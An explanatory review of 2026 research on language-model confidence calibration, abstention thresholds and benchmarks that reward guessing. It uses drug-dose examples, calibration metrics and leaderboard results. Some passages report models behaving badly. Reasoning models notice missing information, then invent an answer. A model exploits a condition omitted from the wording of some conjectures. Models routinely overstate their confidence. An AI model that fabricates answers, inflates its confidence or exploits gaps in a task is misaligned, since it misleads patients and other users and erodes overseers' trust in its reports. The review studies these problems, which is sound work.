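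One rule is to rewrite the text to fit the confidence score. Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give each sentence a score that matches its consistency across samples, then have another model add hedges that fit the scores. On cMFG*, the rewritten text did almost as well as the scores themselves, with 0.82 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 for both with Qwen3-8B. Human evaluators also preferred the rewritten replies to those from Eikema and colleagues' method in at least 95% of comparisons, on naturalness, helpfulness and two other criteria.

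Rewriting an answer to match a confidence score carries any error in the score into the text. Eikema and colleagues' list matches 0.3 with "unlikely", but "It is unlikely that the dose is 500 mg" would again sound like a denial. "500 mg is only a guess, so check the leaflet before taking any" would be clearer. Software should also compare the figures before and after rewriting, in case the second model changes the dose.

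Another rule is to withhold any answer whose confidence score is too low. This stops the 500 mg answer from reaching the patient, but when applied widely it also removes many correct answers. Yona and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with well-calibrated scores that was wrong a quarter of the time. To reduce errors to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.71. Even at 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, the system would discard about 28% of its correct answers.

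The designer could instead show both the sentence and the 0.3, unchanged. This keeps all the information, but the reader has to decide which to believe, and the 0.3 may be lost when someone copies the text. An auditor needs to see both, because rewriting or withholding the answer would hide how often the text and the confidence value disagree.

For a drug dose, withholding the answer is the best of the three options. If the 0.3 is accurate, seven in ten such answers are wrong, and a wrong one can injure someone. The patient should get a reason code, and the system should log the original sentence with its number. For the name of a film director, a wrong guess does little harm, so rewriting the sentence as a guess makes more sense, with the 0.3 left beside it for any software that reads the reply.

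## Whether reported confidence tracks errors

Withholding every answer with a confidence of 0.3 protects a patient only if the wrong answers are the ones that get low confidence. Testing this requires many questions with known answers and a way to score the confidence numbers. One score isn't enough, because the numbers can match accuracy on average and still be useless for finding mistakes.

### Ten answers from three models

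Suppose three models answer the same ten questions about drug doses, and each gets seven right. Model A reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, and Model B reports 0.7 for every answer. Model C reports 0.9 for its seven correct answers and 0.3 for its three wrong ones.

Model B is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 0.7 and is right seven times in ten, while Model A is overconfident by 0.2. For models that use more than one number, testers usually calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the measure Finlay and colleagues used for CALIBER. If bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *n* answers, then

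ECE = sum over bins of (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy in *b* − average confidence in *b*|

Model C's answers fall into two bins. Its seven answers at 0.9 were all correct, a gap of 0.1, and its three answers at 0.3 were all wrong, a gap of 0.3. Its ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16. This is much worse than Model B's ECE, but a pharmacist would still prefer Model C because its confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

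Discrimination measures what the pharmacist likes about Model C. Pairing each of a model's seven correct answers with each of its three wrong ones gives 21 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Model C scores 1 because the correct answer has higher confidence in every pair, while Models A and B score 0.5 because every pair is tied.

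The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For Model A it is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 always | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.7 always | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.9 if correct, 0.3 if wrong | 0.16 | 1 | 0.034 |

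If software sends every answer with reported confidence below 0.8 to a pharmacist, Model A's three wrong doses all reach patients unchecked. The pharmacist has to check all ten of Model B's answers but only the three wrong ones from Model C.

A model can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being correct and the model reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. But the score also depends on accuracy, so a model that was right 99% of the time and always reported 0.99 would score about 0.01 even though its reports wouldn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

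Model B's Brier score of 0.21 equals 0.7 × 0.3, the score of any model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 confidence in every answer. A model with a Brier score above accuracy × (1 − accuracy) would improve its score by reporting its average accuracy every time.

### Three complaints about confidence

People who say a model doesn't know when it is wrong may mean that its reported confidence is too high, that it is no lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, or that it is unreliable on new kinds of task. These problems need different remedies. A designer can correct overconfidence by lowering every number according to a fixed rule, but this doesn't change which answers have higher confidence than others.

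In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found that models carry meaningful information about what they know (recounted in Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). Later tests confirmed this but found that models' stated confidence is usually well above their accuracy.

### Fifteen models and a human

For a broad comparison of recent models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that they could not end up in training data. There were 50 in each of four categories:

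- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- **Mathematics** in which one rounding error leads to a wrong option.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a *Harry Potter* book.
- **Unknowable facts**, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Fifteen models answered every question three times, giving a letter and a confidence rating with each answer. The rating was a whole number from 0 to 100, and in the instructions, 25 meant a random guess. A volunteer also answered all 200 questions, with internet access and one minute per question. The fourth column below uses the measure from Model B.

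| | Accuracy | Brier score | Accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
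| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini's comes from answering correctly. Claude's score is 43% below its baseline, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 28% below. The volunteer had the best result, with a score about half the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence scored no better than a constant would have, and Flash-Lite's scored much worse.

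ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different yardstick, 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% each time. Five of the 15 models do worse than that. It is an odd standard for a model that gets most answers right, since a random guesser with a good Brier score is reliable only about being ignorant.

The human comparison is rough. It rests on one person, and the paper's accuracy figures for that person's four categories average 66%, not 70.5%. The mix of questions also makes ranking easier than it would be in a pharmacy. A model can score well by reporting low confidence on questions nobody could answer, such as the colour of the kiosk, even if its confidence is no lower on the maths answers it gets wrong.

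### Confidence that is too high

Recent models are still overconfident on harder work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, on the sort of task a junior financial analyst does. He wrote 41 questions that each need two to five linked look-ups in a collection of invented credit memos, committee minutes and similar documents. For example, to say whether a fund may add to a holding, an agent has to find the fund's current value and its mandate's limit on how much it can hold.

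One model from each of six laboratories answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection. With only the relevant documents, the easier condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence averaged 98.5, and 82.9% of the answers were right. With the whole collection, it gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence in these averaged 98.4, and 81.4% of them were right.

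This wasn't true of every model. In the easier condition, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90. Their average confidence was 94.5, and 94.8% were right. With the whole collection, 81 answers reached that level. Their average confidence was 93.5, and 88.9% were right.

Sánchez's grading program accepted an answer only if it contained the expected text, so it rejected some correct answers over details such as date format. A more tolerant version changed 46 of roughly 1,470 answers from wrong to right. If these changes were spread evenly, they would add about three percentage points to accuracy, much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 16 or 17 points. But with only 41 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about seven or eight points either way, and Sánchez declines to rank the models.

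The gap was far bigger in research mathematics. On 12 August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. It then estimated its chance of resolving each one. Copies of the model worked on the problems until 1 September, using web search and numerical computation, while other copies reviewed their work.

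The team removed 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions by the time of the forecasts, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and on two the model exploited the team's omission of a condition from the wording. The team checked the claimed solutions to the rest in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Some of these proofs assume geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't yet contain them.

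The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 problems was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). If the forecasts had been calibrated, it would have solved about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem.

The model chose the problems itself, but that doesn't explain the gap, because a calibrated forecaster would have solved about 54 however it had chosen them. However, the model left out problems that it rated below 50%, so the study can't show whether it underrates those. Like CALIBER's early figures, the forecasts were made before the attempts, so they couldn't reflect anything the model learned while working. The model failed to solve the only problem it rated at 90%, which turned out to depend on other inequalities that it couldn't prove.

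Not every model is overconfident. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the best models tended to report 25% confidence even though they picked the right option much more often than that, presumably because the options contained clues to the answer.

### Whether the numbers rank errors

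The forecasts for the conjectures were far too high, yet they contained some information about which problems the model would solve.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems could have used the forecasts to choose them.

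With only nine successes, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Even that interval assumes the problems were independent, but one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The overconfidence is clear, but the ranking could be anything from nearly useless to very good.

Sánchez's audit shows how much models differ in whether their reported confidence tracks their errors. With the whole collection of documents, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max gave 76 answers a confidence of at least 90, and 71 of them were right. Only 20 of its 47 less confident answers were right, so someone checking its work could have started with those 47. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90, so checking only the other five would have missed most of its errors.

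Across all six models, 120 of the 167 wrong answers that came with a confidence score (72%) scored at least 80 out of 100. A provisional regrading lowers that share to about 50%. Even then, software that sent every answer scoring below 80 to an expert would have let through about half the wrong answers.

On simpler questions, reported confidence is often good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, and found AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, with GPT-5.2 the highest. When GPT-5.2 reported 95, its most common number, it was right 85% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for more than two thirds of its answers and was right on 79% of those. Both models were overconfident, but their answers were still more likely to be wrong when they reported lower confidence.

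In some models, stated confidence fails to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* describes open models that were most confident about their fabrications. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was near chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Probes of the model's internal activity reached 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, so the model had some information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

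In many larger models, reported confidence is a useful but imperfect way to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. It fails to rank them in some small models and on some tasks, but the claim that it can't rank errors at all is too broad.

### Difficulty

The same model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports a preregistered test for this effect in 11 models, the newest from mid-2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

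That average combines tests with very different results. On logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, GPT-4o reported 86% confidence but got 36% right, while the reasoning model o3 reported 82% confidence and got 97% right. Nearly all the models were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and estimate the probability that its guess is within five years of the truth. Official life tables give the true probability for any guess. Narrowing the margin to one year makes the task harder, and widening it to ten or 20 makes it easier.

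When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the wider range, but by much less than the true probability did.

Noise can produce this pattern without any vanity. If confidence is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A designer who tests a chatbot on easy dosage questions may therefore find it too cautious and raise its confidence numbers, making them more dangerous on hard questions.

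The newer models in Sánchez's audit show a similar pattern. When Qwen3.8-Max had to search the whole collection, its accuracy fell 13 percentage points, from 87% to 74%, but its average confidence, calculated from his table, fell only about seven points, from 92 to 85.

### Model size, reasoning and the scale

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, because the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score. Part of that advantage is just better answers. On ECE, which depends less directly on accuracy, the pattern breaks down. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower Brier score than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a higher ECE (0.141 against 0.110). Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a slightly higher ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

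Newer models don't always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had the worst Brier score of the 15 models.

More reasoning helps up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. It was 0.121 at high effort, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that model capability mattered more than reasoning effort. In that study, models estimated quantities such as health statistics and gave ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. No combination of model and effort produced ranges that contained it more than 44% of the time.

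The confidence scale makes a smaller difference. Dai and Wang asked the same questions with several scales and scored each scale by a ratio, where 1 means that the reported confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's accuracy allows. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio for all seven models compared, including from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and gave the lowest ratios.

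Cutting off the bottom of the scale made the results worse. With a range of 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69, and the model crowded its confidence reports even closer to the top instead of spreading them over the new range. A designer who wants to spare users from alarming low numbers should leave the model's scale alone and change how the interface displays the numbers.

Rewording the request for a confidence score can also change what happens to an answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes asking two models about the same fixed answers again, with the request paraphrased. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. An answer might therefore go to a patient under one wording and to a pharmacist under another.

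### New kinds of task

A model may seem well calibrated because it has seen the test, or something very like it, in training. The life tables behind LifeEval are public, so Michael and colleagues checked whether the models were using them. They had another model read the reasoning in all 8,261 responses, and it found clear use of specific values from the tables in 22% of them. The share was about 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and zero for GPT-4o.

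Those two models had some of the lowest calibration errors on the test, and Gemini's was the lowest at 0.025. But memory doesn't fully explain these low errors, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed clear use of the tables in just one response and had an ECE of 0.040. The hard-easy effect also remained when the team kept only responses with no sign of the tables. The good results on ffrench-Constant and colleagues' private questions are further evidence that models can be fairly well calibrated on questions they haven't seen.

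Stated confidence can be less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question than on new questions of a familiar kind. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares results on questions like those used in training with results on other kinds. One of its measures takes the most common answer among several attempts and averages the confidence stated for it. Without the paper's own training method, the expected calibration error (ECE) on this measure was 0.176 on familiar kinds of question and 0.305 on the others. CALIBER also had a far higher ECE on obscure facts than on the maths it had trained for.

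Both comparisons may confound novelty with difficulty. CALIBER's models got nearly all the obscure questions wrong, and a model is likely to be overconfident on questions that hard even if they are familiar. The open conjectures are likewise both new and extremely difficult. To isolate novelty, a tester would need a familiar set and an unfamiliar set of questions that the model answers equally well. Until then, designers can safely conclude only that good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another, whether the cause is novelty or difficulty.

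### Stated and computed confidence on the same answers

A designer could ignore a model's stated confidence and compute a score from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated samples. *Causal Evidence* found that token probabilities did better than second-pass ratings on multiple-choice questions. Other comparisons on the same answers differ on which method does better, partly because of how the researchers measured it.

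*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that stated confidence and token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, but that stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20. Michael and colleagues also found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in most of their comparisons on GPT-4o and two Llama models. They warn that comparing the two measures is unfair when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", its answer token is almost certain to be "C", however weak the reasoning was.

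The prompt can also determine whether stated confidence or token probability tracks errors better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. One prompt was only the question, and another was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

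The token score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. A likely reason is that a bare question invites a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable even when it is right. The token score's AUROC was 0.57 with the bare question and 0.76 with the original prompt, while the stated number's AUROC was 0.70 with both, so the prompt would have determined whether a researcher recommended the stated number or token probabilities. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were also sensitive to the prompt.

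Models' stated confidence did a poor job of separating correct answers from wrong ones when Kim and Kang had them rate answers they were given instead of their own. The correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 22% of pairs it got less. On questions the models had got wrong, they gave their own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one. A chatbot that rates doses written by a different system may therefore need its own calibration test.

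Repeated samples take more computation than either method and don't reliably track errors better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence*, two models answered 100 trivia questions. Their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. Four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight appeared in every sample. The AUROCs are imprecise with so few errors, but resampling can't catch firmly learned mistakes like those six.

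The results are less clear on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, on 50 questions from the GPQA science set. Agreement among samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence. But stated confidence had the lower average error rate when answers were added one at a time, starting with the most confident, at 0.30 against 0.44 (lower is better). The uncertainty was too wide to tell which measure was better overall. On 50 competition maths problems, the model stated a usable confidence number for only three.

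| Same answers, AUROC | Stated | Token probabilities | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* | 0.74 | 0.76 | |
| Kim and Kang, bare question | 0.70 | 0.57 | |
| Kim and Kang, original prompt | 0.70 | 0.76 | |
| *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, first model | 0.956 | | 0.765 |
| *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, second model | 0.937 | | 0.790 |

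The rows come from different models and questions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The results give no general reason to replace stated confidence with a computed figure. For a chatbot that answers dosage questions, the designer should collect graded dosage questions, including hard ones, and compare the methods under the exact prompt that patients will use. The prompt matters because a confidence cut-off of 0.7 that divides the answers sensibly under one prompt might reject nearly all of them under another.

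## When a model should decline to answer

When software compares a confidence number with a cut-off, someone has to choose the cut-off. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with how much good a right one does. A student and a hospital could therefore choose different cut-offs for the same question about the drug labetalol.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

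*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Answering pays only when this is above zero, which means when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Call this threshold *t*. Solving for *L* gives the cost of an error that goes with any threshold:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points by answering, so it should abstain. With a 0.8 chance, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so it should answer.

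| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score at 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Abstaining can cause harm, since a patient who has to wait for a pharmacist may go without treatment. If the penalty is 0.4 points for the delay and still 3 for an error, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

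The rule depends on the model's true chance of being right, but an overconfident model reports a higher chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 82.9% of its confident answers in the easier part of Sánchez's audit. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 9, those answers would average about −0.7 points, and the user would be better off without them.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize errors. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still invent facts after so much work to stop them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different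 dates, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, too rarely to be useful to someone who wants the date, but often enough to score higher on average than leaving the answer blank.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It can't work out facts such as birthdays from patterns in that text, and some of them appear there only once, for example in a single obituary. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

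Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores. Suppose two versions differ only in that one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses. The version that guesses will get some extra answers right and lose no points for its wrong ones, so it will rank higher.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. But its grading guide gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

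*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the revised version of the paper, compares two older OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had ranked lower because it abstained, not because it knew less.

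### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the threshold and the penalty to the question, so that the model can decide whether to risk answering. Their 2025 paper suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, though it misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2 instead of 3. With the penalty stated, a tester can check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, without asking it for a confidence number. Kalai and colleagues want to make this change to the popular tests because a separate test for invented facts has little influence compared with them.

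The 2026 version tests this on four models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tests a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The scores below subtract 1 point for each error.

| | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
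| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, and the safeguard helped them further. When no penalty was stated and the models were scored on ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would remove it. But stating the penalty alone didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, and would have done better by declining every question.

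Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps on questions with a stated penalty of zero. That result provides little evidence about abstention, because for those questions they replaced the safeguard with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

Other researchers accept the argument but see other pressures to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that models also learn from human ratings, and that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. New scoring rules for tests would not remove that pressure.

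Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that abstains sensibly when a test's instructions include the penalty for wrong answers may therefore still guess when a patient asks about labetalol. They also acknowledge that scoring every reply as right, wrong or an abstention leaves no category for hedged answers.

Hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain, as OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, notes. But a model that can't reliably tell its good answers from its bad ones must also withhold many good ones, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

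The evidence that test scores have caused models to guess is also mostly indirect. The comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but it doesn't show that developers trained o4-mini to guess for that reason.

### A public scoreboard with a penalty for errors

At least one well-known scoreboard penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health and other fields, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The main score runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, so a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5.

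Soon after the benchmark launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's list with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the test, so these scores may be out of date.

The April 2026 results show how much the penalty matters. On Artificial Analysis's list, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its score of 20 ranked third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right.

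Those figures imply that GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all the questions and declined 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on about 46%, wrong on 20% and declined about a third. From these shares, anyone can work out how the two models would score under other penalties, assuming that they gave the same answers:

| Cost of an error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 46 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 |
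| 3 | −54 | −13 |

GPT-5.5 is the better choice for someone who can tolerate errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 for someone who can't. For a user with a threshold of 0.75, where each error loses three points, both are worse than a system that never answers. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in September, does better but still scores below zero. It got 67% of the questions right and scored 43, so it must have been wrong on about 24%, which gives it −5 under the three-point penalty. A model that knew about the higher penalty might decline more often and score better.

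The hallucination rate is misleading without the accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Reasoning models and questions with no answer

For some questions, a model should abstain at almost any threshold. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Any particular amount is very unlikely to be right, so a model should ask for the weight even if errors matter little.

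Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lacked a necessary detail, some had a false premise, and others had an answer that had changed since the model was trained. They tested 20 models and counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it also gave a partial answer. This definition is much broader than leaving the answer field empty. They used a small language model to classify the replies, and a check found that it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

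The models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none of those in MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than versions without that training. The drop occurred even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

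These models often noted in their reasoning that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite final answer. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on questions that had answers, but generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) increased abstention but didn't solve the problem.

One likely reason is that reasoning training usually rewards correct final answers and gives nothing for abstaining, like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This supports the argument about guessing more directly than a ranking of finished models does, though it comes from a single small model.

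All the models in *AbstentionBench* date from early 2025 or before, so the 24% may not apply to current ones. Newer models seem able to recognise at least some unanswerable questions, since the best in *Confidence Bench* reported low confidence on them. But they had to choose an option, so we can't tell whether they would have declined. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high reasoning effort and 43 at the next level up. The extra reasoning didn't raise the score, but a one-point drop is too small to be evidence of harm.

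### Whether models use their confidence

A model could learn to say "I don't know" in response to certain topics or phrasings without using its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this on four older models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers first measured each model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that had no option to abstain, then asked the same questions with that option added.

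GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence, measured from token probabilities, was by far the best predictor of which ones. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or features of its wording. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, as if an error lost it a little over 3 points. The prompt didn't give that number, but it included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry" and a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. A different prompt might well produce a different threshold.

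To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 correct answers that the model had given with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

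A statistical analysis attributed about 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. The analysis doesn't fully separate the two, because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The difference they added may therefore also have directly made the model more or less likely to abstain.

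Using confidence to decide whether to answer doesn't guarantee good decisions. When Gemma answered 93% of the questions, 53.7% of its answers were right. When it answered only 33.5% of them, 59.2% were right. Declining most of the questions raised its accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points.

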